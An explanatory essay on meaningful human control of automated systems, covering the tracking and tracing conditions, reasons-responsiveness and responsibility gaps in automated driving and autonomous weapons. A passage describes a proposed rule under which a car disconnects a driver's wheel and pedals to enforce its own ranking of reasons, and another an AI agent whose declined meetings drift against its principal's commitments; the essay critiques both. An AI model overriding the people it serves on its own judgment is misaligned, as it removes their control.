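# Tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control, and designs that discourage people from exercising it

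## Why a human in the loop may not be in control

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an automated system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. A person's presence does not guarantee it. In a car with partial driving automation, Level 2 on the scale of the standards body SAE International, the system steers and sets the speed, while the driver must supervise it the whole time and remains responsible. Although she is legally driving, she is in practice closer to a passenger. On a motorway she may have done nothing but watch for half an hour, and if the car misreads a junction she has perhaps a second or two to notice, work out what has gone wrong and take over.

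*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same driver to show how a mismatch in speed can defeat control, because she might not have enough time to react when the automation reaches a situation it cannot handle. Skill is also a problem, since drivers have learned to handle a vehicle and supervising one is a different task. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* treats this mismatch as central to the human-factors problem. After reviewing crashes of partly automated cars, Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues suggested that there may be a gap in control over such vehicles, and asked who is actually in control. The usual answer is that the driver is, because she is "in the loop", meaning that a human has a place somewhere in the chain from sensing to action. Much of the theory of meaningful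 human control starts from dissatisfaction with that answer.

### Origin of the term

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on controlling harmful weapons, argued for such control in *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the term.

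The British government had promised parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise but considered it insufficient. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor, and said it was "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal. Article 36 also pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters. If setting a few parameters counts as control, a requirement of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. The organisation therefore called for three things in each individual attack: adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects; a positive action by a human operator to start the attack; and accountability for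 those who assess the information and carry out the attack. That November, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), it asked diplomats at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the idea of meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise also matters outside warfare, since many jobs consist of approving what a computer proposes.

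Diplomacy on autonomous weapons has moved slowly. At UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, countries gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord and did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Why presence and influence fall short

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on before anyone had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one that engineers could design for. They begin with the ways a person can be in the loop without being in control.

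One reason a human in the loop may not be in control is a lack of information or options. Someone may be able to influence part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. Or their job may be to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. Nothing happens unless they push it, but they have no basis for choosing differently.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that even a person whose deliberate actions shape the outcome may not be in control. She may be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or in no position to understand what the system can actually do. They mention a 2016 crash in which a driver died while his car was in automated mode, after the system had classified a large white truck ahead as a piece of sky. A driver in such a car has a working brake pedal, but if he believes that the car can detect trucks, he has no reason to press it until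 very late.

The law gives another reason not to treat causal influence alone as meaningful control. Some kinds of liability, such as strict liability, require little more than a causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government can insist that a person will always answer for what a machine does, but holding that person responsible may be unfair, and may also fail in court, if they lacked the relevant kind of control.

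Being able to override an automated system, by replacing or cancelling what it is doing or recommends, also does not prove that a person is in control. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems that steer the aircraft clear of danger and coordinate with other planes nearby. In a split-second emergency, the default policy is to defer to the system, but an override is warranted in some cases, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding his own system. The pilot has the same means of overriding in both kinds of emergency, so how much control she has depends on whether she can tell within seconds which kind she is in.

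### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of sufficient human control on philosophical work on free will, which includes a long debate about the control that moral responsibility requires. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires a special power to escape ordinary causes. Machines have no such power, so on this view handing any decision to a machine might by itself remove responsibility for it. Others conclude that nobody is ever responsible for anything, in which case designers cannot distinguish systems that preserve responsibility from systems that don't. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even though their actions have causes. Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume required only that an action flow from the agent's own desires and intentions. Modern compatibilists think this is too weak, because a seriously disordered person's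 actions can also meet that condition, and they require rational control. Counting anyone with causal influence over a machine as being in control of it is too weak in much the same way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt the version called guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. It concerns the process, or "mechanism", that leads to an action, and it has two parts.

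The first part is reasons-responsiveness. The process must be able to register strong reasons to act, or not to act, and bring the agent to behave accordingly, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. For example, an agoraphobic sees from her window that somebody in the street needs help. She could help at no serious risk and accepts that she ought to, but her phobia makes it extremely difficult to go out, so she stays indoors. The process registers the reason to help but does not bring her to act on it.

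The second part is ownership, which means that the process must be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza think an agent makes it her own by "taking responsibility" for it. She sees that her decisions have effects in the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for those effects, and she holds both views on the basis of suitable evidence. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this test, because he knows that he chose a random procedure and cannot shift the blame for the result to the coin. A victim of psychological manipulation or brainwashing fails it because the reasons he acts on are somebody else's, even though he may weigh and act on them flexibly enough to be reasons-responsive.

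Guidance control does not depend on how many alternatives the agent has. Fischer and Ravizza ask what would have happened had the reasons been different in order to learn about the process that actually operated. The agent need not have been able to bring about that other scenario. Adding an override button to an automated system therefore gives the operator another alternative, but it does not establish that the process that ends in braking or not braking, or in approving or refusing, responds to reasons.

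### The system in the wide sense

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the account by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act. The "system" then includes the operators and their interfaces as well as the device, and designing for control extends to the surroundings in which the device works and the social rules around it. Their example is an automated vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Designers could improve its software or give the vehicle a separate lane so that it never meets them. Training and licensing also matter. In a car with assisted cruise control, somebody has to find out whether drivers can reasonably be expected to supervise as the designers assume. If they can't, they may need new training.

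On one account, meaningful human control over a system has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would change if those reasons changed. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

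A person outside the loop may also have control. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Others reply that a commander who follows proper targeting procedures beforehand can keep enough control without anyone present at the moment of engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree in principle, since control need not be close in space or time to its effects. However, they doubt that existing procedures are sufficient, because commanders may not be able to understand the weapons well enough. The Delft project on automated driving applied the same broad view of control to cars. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) assumes that control belongs with people and institutions rather than hardware and software, and aims to protect safety and reduce responsibility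 gaps.

A responsibility gap exists when a system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. A control gap, by contrast, exists when an agent has less control than they morally ought to have. A responsibility gap can exist even when a court convicts someone. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after the system failed to brake in time and the operator on board did not intervene. Abbink and colleagues recount that the court found only the operator liable, although the US National Transportation Safety Board named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause and the state regulator arguably bore some responsibility. They argue more generally that the law cannot declare someone to have been in control just because it would be convenient to hold someone accountable; control must first be established on independent grounds.

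### Rival readings, and the case of the discouraged driver

Not everyone accepts the Delft account, or even the term. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice" and argues that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role in military operations. In 2014, UNIDIR noticed that people were already dropping Article 36's qualifier "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what the control was supposed to be over. Some took the phrase to require an operator who makes every critical decision, while others thought careful design and reliable performance were enough. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that there is still no universally accepted definition.

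The philosopher Robbins examines the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word. "Meaningful" might qualify the human, in which case someone with no medical training could not oversee software that reads X-rays. It might qualify the control, which is the usual reading, or it might refer to the things in life that people want to control themselves. The human might be the operator, the designer, the government or the person about whom the system decides. The control might be over training data, over inputs and outputs, or over where anyone may use such a system. Robbins does not say which meaning is correct, but his list is a useful warning that a system can leave its operator in control while the people subject to its decisions have none. The Delft account is narrower, but it has the advantage of tying control to responsibility and giving conditions that a particular system can fail to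 meet.

Both conditions are easiest to apply when something is plainly missing, such as time, information or understanding. Suppose the driver on the motorway has all of these. She knows her car's limits, sees the hazard early, and can turn the wheel. But each time she has corrected the steering before, the whole system has switched off with a jolt and an alarm, and she has had to set it up again, so she has learned to leave it alone. Because the design discourages her from intervening, it is unclear whether she is in control and whether she is to blame if she waits too long.

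The theory partly applies to her case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to find out when drivers are "able and motivated" to do their part, and this car wears down their motivation. Like her, the agoraphobic could in a sense have acted, by opening the door. They also list "strong nudging", alongside brainwashing and manipulation, among the influences that can defeat ownership. But an irritating alarm is far milder than a phobia, let alone brainwashing, and the two conditions as they state them do not settle how much discouragement it takes before the ability to intervene stops counting as control.

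## Tracking: whether the system responds to human reasons

Whether the driver who has learned to leave the wheel alone is in control depends partly on what it means for a system to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their answer from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge.

### Nozick's two conditionals

Nozick asked what turns a true belief into knowledge. The traditional answer is justification, but people can have a justified true belief and still not know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. A viewer goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. While she was in the kitchen, it started to rain, and the BBC began showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer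 does win. Her belief is true and justified, but she would have believed it even if he had lost.

Nozick therefore added two conditions. To know a proposition P, a person must believe it, it must be true, and:

- if P were false, she would not believe P;
- if P were true, she would believe P.

Both are subjunctive conditionals. They concern what would happen if things were different, so a belief can be correct and still fail them. Since P is true, meeting the condition about truth requires that she would still believe P if other circumstances varied a little. The tennis viewer fails the condition about falsehood. A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

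The same test works for a device if "believes" becomes "indicates". Suppose a machine-learning system learns to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, and it labels every new picture correctly. The wolf pictures have snow in the background and the husky pictures don't, and the system has learned to detect the snow. Let P be "this animal is a wolf". The system labels a husky in the snow "wolf", although P is false, and when P is true but the wolf is on grass, it labels the animal "husky". It fails both conditionals despite its perfect record. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would not expose the fault, because the wolves in that collection appear with snow and the huskies without it.

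Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the conditionals to hold across a wide variety of possible situations but do not demand perfection. A probabilistic system can still track something, and how reliable it has to be depends on its purpose. Tracking also depends on what the users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

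### Facts and reasons

Just as knowledge requires a person to track facts, control, on this account, requires a system to track the morally relevant facts. The system must also track the moral reasons of the relevant people and put those reasons into effect. The full tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the outcome.

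Suppose a commander will not attack a building with children inside. Her targeting system tracks the facts if it would report children when, and only when, they were there. It tracks her reasons if its behaviour would change when her reasons did. If the people inside turned out to be young men carrying explosives, she might have reason to treat them as a legitimate target, and the system would have to adjust to that change in her reasons.

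A system can detect the relevant facts without responding to them properly, or have good rules for responding but miss the facts. A car might detect every cyclist and still pass each of them with ten centimetres to spare, because nobody gave it any reason to leave more room. Another might have excellent rules for giving way to trucks but fail to recognise one, as in the 2016 crash. Errors about facts can also become errors about reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a British naval defence system that, on their account, classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly during the Falklands War because Exocets were French, although Argentina had fired this one. The commanders had reason to shoot down enemy missiles, but the system responded to the missile's make rather than to who had fired it.

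Because tracking concerns what a system would do, a good record is weak evidence of it. A better test is to change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) did this with vision-language models, which take in images and text and can recommend a manoeuvre. In its scenario, an automated car is stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road, and double solid yellow lines forbid it to cross into the other lane. The researchers first adjusted the prompt until the model's answers were stable. They then compared its recommendations with and without explicit human reasons in the prompt, while varying the time to a collision with oncoming traffic, whether there was a vehicle behind, and how long the car had already waited.

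Stating the reasons moved the recommendations towards those of human experts, but the effect was uneven, and some changes in the situation affected the recommendations more than others. This kind of test is more informative than asking a model to explain its choice, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that played no part in the decision. However, this test covered only one manoeuvre, and the researchers supplied the reasons in writing, whereas a car on the road has to identify which reasons apply.

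### Proximal and distal reasons

A driver may have several reasons for steering right, such as to leave the motorway, to get home, to be in bed early and to do well at work the next day. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are close to a single action, while distal reasons, such as plans, values and laws, are further from it.

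Mecacci and Santoni de Sio start from a model of driving that John Michon published in 1985 and that traffic psychologists and engineers still use. Michon divided driving into operational control (steering and braking), tactical manoeuvring and strategic planning, with the higher levels constraining the lower. On this model, a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to her operations, manoeuvres or plans. They think this condition is too easy to satisfy. Somebody who has merely chosen a destination might count as being in control of a car whose workings she does not understand. Software that turns the wheels would also count as a controller, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash.

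They therefore extend the model to include norms and values, which can belong to people who are nowhere near the car.

| Kind of reason | Example | Michon's level | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention (most proximal) | Brake now | Operational control | Driver |
| Manoeuvre | Take this exit | Tactical manoeuvring | Driver |
| Plan | Get home safely | Strategic planning | Driver or passenger |
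| Norm or value (most distal) | Help the victims of a crash | None | Lawmakers, society |

Distal reasons are usually further from the action in time and more complex than proximal ones. A plan to go home breaks down into roads, turns and changes of speed, but the intention to brake does not. Only the order of the reasons matters, not the length of the delay. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater waits around 14 minutes for it to respond, but her intention to steer is still the most proximal reason.

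A car can respond to all of its driver's proximal reasons without responding to the distal ones. The Tesla in the 2016 crash would have slowed down if its driver had braked and turned if he had steered. In an older car, that might be enough to show that he was in control. But his distal reasons were to let the car drive for a while and to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to these in two ways. It did not detect the truck. Before that, it did not detect that the driver, who had ignored several warnings, was not going to intervene, so it did not slow down gradually and stop in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more human control. A better automated system might have served this driver's reasons better than his access to the brake did.

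Under one proposed rule, a highly automated car should respond to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that remain, it should respond to the most proximal. In one example, Lucy distrusts her autopilot and drives home manually through thick fog. The car lets her until it detects a wreck in her lane, then swerves gently around it, because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her more distal plan to get home safely. In another, John reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he has a duty to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects the wheel and pedal, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help.

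This rule is flawed because a reason's distance from an action is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver can miss her only by crossing a solid line. The intention to swerve is proximal and the traffic law is distal, so a car that applied the rule literally would stay in its lane. To avoid this, someone would have to give the car a further reason to protect life and rank it above the law about solid lines. The scale is useful for sorting reasons, but someone still has to decide how much weight each one gets. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present their rule only as an example, and they accept that other rules could give drivers more freedom.

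### Whose reasons count

John's car tracks the reasons of lawmakers and accident victims over those of its driver. The 2018 definition allows this because it requires only that the reasons be human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that a system may be under meaningful human control even if it does not always track its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of other people in the chain, such as designers, programmers and legislators. They think an automated car should obey all traffic rules set by public authorities and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's personal interpretation of them.

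A car can respond to lawmakers' and designers' reasons through its surroundings as well as its software. When it stops at a traffic light, it is responding to the intentions of the people who planned the junction. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio compare this with public transport. A train passenger plans to arrive at a certain place and time but relies on other people to make the more proximal decisions, such as the route and speed. In the same way, a car with no driver could be under human control if it responded properly to its passengers' plans and to the law.

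However, almost any system responds to somebody's reasons. If a manufacturer prefers drivers not to interfere, a car that resists their steering tracks that preference very well, even if it fails to track a driver's good reason to turn. The condition therefore depends heavily on which reasons count as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this, and say that designers must first establish, for each kind of system, whose reasons matter, which of their reasons matter and how responsive the system has to be. A care robot should probably be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Two people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the norms the system should follow.

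### The unlawful commander

One example in the 2018 paper makes it harder to say which reasons count as "relevant". A commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, but she uses it to carry out an unlawful attack and gains the military advantage she wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition. It ignores some important moral reasons, but it responds to the "(wrong) relevant moral reasons" of the person who deploys it, and to the features of the environment that she wants it to respond to.

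This verdict is well motivated, because the attack was deliberate and the commander is plainly to blame for it. It would be odd if her choice of weapon put the attack outside human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also call meaningful human control necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good.

The verdict is hard to reconcile with their earlier agreement with critics that current robots are likely to fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. This inability therefore counts against control only when a commander wants to fight lawfully. One could make the two positions consistent by letting the commander's aims determine which reasons are relevant, but then any aim would qualify and the word "moral" would be redundant. Alternatively, one could let "moral" limit the relevant reasons and include the protection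 of civilians among them, but then the weapon does not track those reasons.

### Motivating and normative reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is the reason for which somebody acts. On a common view, it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, and most philosophers take it to be a fact. Suppose Alida brings an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. She could also make the opposite mistake of knowing that it will rain but failing to see that this is a reason to bring an umbrella.

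The distinction applies to both proximal and distal reasons. A driver may wrongly believe that turning right leads to her exit, a mistake about a proximal reason, or that getting home early will help her career, a mistake about a distal one. In either case, a car that tracked only her intentions would act on the mistake.

Veluwenkamp finds that people who apply the tracking condition tend to interpret it in terms of motivating reasons. One study of truck platoons counted as a reason any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour. He argues that this is a mistake because the condition comes from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, which are meant to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction is not responsible for taking drugs. She has plenty of motivating reasons, including a strong desire for the drug and a belief that it will satisfy her, but she cannot act on the good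 reasons she has to stop. If the tracking condition gets its plausibility from such theories, it has to concern normative reasons too.

This argument is persuasive, and it changes the case of the unlawful commander. Her aim gives her a motivating reason to attack but does not justify the attack, so the weapon by itself fails to track the relevant reasons. This failure does not necessarily excuse her. As Veluwenkamp summarises Fischer and Ravizza, the process behind an action must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, but it need only lead the agent to act on them in some. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for doing wrong. The commander understood the law and could have held the weapon back. If the system in the wide sense includes her, it could have responded to the reasons against the attack, and she ignored them. On this reading, the 2018 paper is right that the attack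 was under human control, but because the wider system could respond to those reasons rather than because the weapon did what she wanted.

Tracking only normative reasons also has a drawback. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he means to bet his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. It would be reasonable, though, for a car to refuse a passenger who wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. Kozlovski discusses a proposal to give each system an explicit moral domain, which limits the reasons it considers. The car might have instructions to stay off lawns except in an emergency and to ignore passengers' reasons for choosing a destination.

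### Reasons that everyone shares

Veluwenkamp thinks the condition runs into another problem once it concerns normative reasons. Some reasons are agent-relative, meaning they refer back to the person who has them. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, that is a reason for me and not for a stranger. Other reasons are agent-neutral. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, anyone who could produce as much happiness by visiting her has the same reason. According to classical utilitarianism and many other theories that judge actions by their consequences, all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

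He argues that an account of meaningful human control should let us identify who is responsible when a system causes harm. The account's supporters hold that tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons a system tracks are the people in control of it. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part. When an automated car brakes for a pedestrian, for example, its operator and its designer both have a reason to want this. On the utilitarian view it is the same reason, so we cannot tell from the car's response which of them is in control. He concludes that the account is incompatible with a widely held family of moral theories.

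Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then many consequentialists could not adopt their account of control. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are states of that person's mind, but they would lose the support of theories of moral responsibility. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only the tracing condition for that. He prefers this last option. It fits the 2018 definitions fairly well, since only the tracing condition required identifying a particular person. But it gives up the attractive idea that a lawmaker or designer could be responsible for what a system does because it tracks their reasons, even without any direct causal link.

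In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to keep the connection between tracking and responsibility. They consider an AI agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It declines some meetings, and each refusal is sensible because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The agent has responded well to proximal reasons but badly to a distal one, her commitment to mentoring.

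On their view, she has that commitment because of her role as the supervisor of these students, just as she has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution. Even if any rational person would share the ultimate justification for confidentiality, it enters her advance instructions to the agent through the positions she holds. Baum and colleagues conclude that her reasons are agent-relative "by construction", so an agent that tracks them is tracking hers in particular.

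The reply works well for her because one person sets the agent's task and her roles are clear. Baum and colleagues accept that it covers only cases where someone has such a role. The reply is less helpful when several people's roles give them the same reason. A driver, a car manufacturer and a safety regulator all have a duty to protect pedestrians. Their roles explain why each has that duty, but when the car brakes, it responds to a reason all three share. To find out who was in control, one would still have to ask what each of them understood and was able to do, which are questions about tracing.

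### When reasons do not pick out one best action

Kozlovski raises a different objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count. Sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, but do not make them equally good either. He calls this reasons underdetermination. In his main example, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, and neither is better for her. The two careers are not exactly equal, or a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the question, and it probably would not. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. More information would not necessarily help someone choose between them.

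Kozlovski holds that a system that meets the tracking condition has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and decide what to do on that basis. He argues that none of the existing ways of applying the condition can handle underdetermination. Restricting a system to normative reasons does not help, since the reasons for law and for the clarinet are both good ones. A moral domain excludes some reasons, but those that remain may still conflict. He thinks the proximity scale could resolve such conflicts only by giving every reason a numerical value, and for many comparisons there may be no genuine unit of measurement. In his example, an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who mutinied over unpaid wages has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski considers it absurd to have software score each consideration and calculate the ideal punishment,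 though somebody could design it.

The criticism of the scale is partly unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not need exact values. They say that only the relative position of reasons matters. But an ordering does not solve the problem, because justice and reconciliation are both distal reasons and neither is obviously closer to the officer's decision. Even if one were closer, that would not show that it should prevail.

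Underdetermination is less damaging to the basic idea of tracking. Nozick's conditionals concern how a system would respond if things were different, and a system can meet this test without always finding a single best answer. It can rule out clearly wrong options and stop recommending an option when new facts make it wrong. If the mutineers turned out to have killed someone, for example, software advising the officer should no longer treat a full pardon as acceptable. But tracking cannot explain why the system chose one acceptable option over another. Unless somebody makes that choice deliberately, an arbitrary feature of the software will determine it. The same problem affects experiments like *CARE-Drive*, which compare a model's choice with the one that experts recommend. Where overtaking the cyclist and staying behind are both reasonable, a model that disagrees with the experts may still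 be tracking the relevant reasons.

Tracing is also harder in these cases. Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and the reasons favour neither. A doctor who follows the recommendation should be able to justify it. Knowing that the system took the patient's age into account is not enough, because other factors favoured the other patient. She needs to know how the designers traded the factors off. Kozlovski makes the same point with a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy, which is a reason to choose the banana but does not explain why the system didn't choose the pear. Kozlovski also warns that people who see several reasonable options may feel unsure and be less inclined to contest the system's recommendation. They would then have less ownership of the decision, even though they are free to reject the recommendation.

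Designers could make a system detect such cases and pass them to a human. Some theorists go further and say it should make no recommendation when the reasons are underdetermined. Kozlovski notes that this would make a system much less useful if such cases are common, as he believes they are. Designers could instead remove the vagueness by choosing one precise definition of "better", such as a fixed formula for ranking patients. This keeps the system usable, but the designer's choice then replaces the doctor's, and she can answer for the result only if she knows about that choice. Chang herself thinks a person facing options on a par can commit to one and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski leaves open how to build that into an AI system. The most promising use of the idea may be to have the system present both patients as acceptable choices, with the considerations on each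 side, and require the doctor to choose before it proceeds. That would take more of her time, but she would know there was a choice to make.

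## Tracing: whether someone understands the system and accepts responsibility for it

Several people may share the reason that an automated system responds to, so determining which of them was in control requires asking what each understood about the system and their own part in what it does. The tracing condition concerns this kind of understanding and takes its name from an older idea in moral philosophy.

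### The drunk driver

Dan gets drunk at a party and drives home, his reflexes so impaired that he runs over a pedestrian. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, use this case to show why a theory of responsibility has to look at more than the moment of the harm. People usually have an excuse if they could not help what they did, or if they did not know what would happen and could not have been expected to. Dan could not help hitting the pedestrian at that moment, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to get drunk, which he could help, and he knew or should have known where it might lead.

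Tracing can also lead to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that the driver would no longer be responsible if another person had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes. They also mention a well-known example in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to have all of them shot if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain, because the threat comes from him. A designer who leaves an operator with only bad options is in some ways like the captain.

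Philosophers mostly use tracing to connect the earlier and later actions of one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases involving several people, with intelligent machines between them and the outcome. For example, an airline pilot has a duty to check his equipment before he flies, but he cannot check everything himself, so he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did a bad job and the pilot cannot avoid a collision as a result, responsibility may trace back to that person.

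### The two parts of the condition

In its formal version, the tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may rightly praise or blame them for those effects, given their role.

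Both parts come from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership. Somebody has to relate to an automated system as the man who tosses a coin relates to his random procedure. Tracing Dan's responsibility means starting from a harm and looking for an earlier choice. The formal condition, by contrast, applies before anything has gone wrong, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say its purpose is partly to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm.

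Short versions of the tracing condition can omit the requirement that someone understand the system. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, describes the condition as the possibility of tracing responsibility for a system's behaviour to at least one human. Taken literally, this description would be satisfied by a contract that names a responsible person, regardless of what that person knew about the system.

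The full condition can require considerable knowledge. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads*, take this to include practical skill in using the system as well as knowledge of how it works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how much training its operators have had. An official procedure can require her to assess all this even if she is unable to do so.

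### Why one person must meet both parts

Suppose the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits well but don't feel responsible for how anyone uses it, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it, and together the two groups have all the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control, and that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because no single person both understands the weapon and recognizes their own responsibility for its use.

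The reason for insisting on a single person is practical as well as moral. Suppose the weapon sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks. The programmers know this but see no need to act on it, while the commanders would act on it but don't know. It would also be hard to blame either group fairly, because the commanders could say that nobody told them and the programmers could say that deployment was not their job.

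Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a parallel case with cars. A manufacturer knows the limits of its automation, and perhaps also the mental limits of the people who will supervise it, but has drivers accept terms and conditions that shift all responsibility for the resulting accidents to them. The driver knows she is responsible but badly overestimates the car or her own ability to take over in time. Overestimating herself matters even if she understands the car perfectly, because the car's safety depends partly on how quickly she can react.

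| Person | Understands what the system can do | Sees that others may rightly hold them responsible | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer of the weapon | Yes | No | No |
| Commander who overestimates the weapon | No | Yes | No |
| Car manufacturer | Yes | No | No |
| Driver who overestimates the car | No | Yes | No |
| Commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

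Only the commander who knowingly carries out an unlawful attack meets the condition, so meeting it is clearly no guarantee of good conduct.

The programmers are harder to classify than the table suggests. The condition only requires that a person be "in the position to understand" that others may blame them, and people who know their weapon's limits could probably work this out. Whether the programmers are in that position seems to depend on whether their assumption about the commanders is reasonable. If the army has assured them that every commander takes a thorough course on the weapon, they have little reason to expect blame. If they know there is no such course, they are in a position to see their responsibility and have simply failed to think about it. They would then meet the condition as worded, even though nobody is watching for the weapon's mistakes.

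Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to require more than being in a position to understand, since they also say that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own. The weaker reading is enough for assigning blame afterwards, because someone who could easily have understood has a poor excuse, but to prevent harm, someone has to actually understand.

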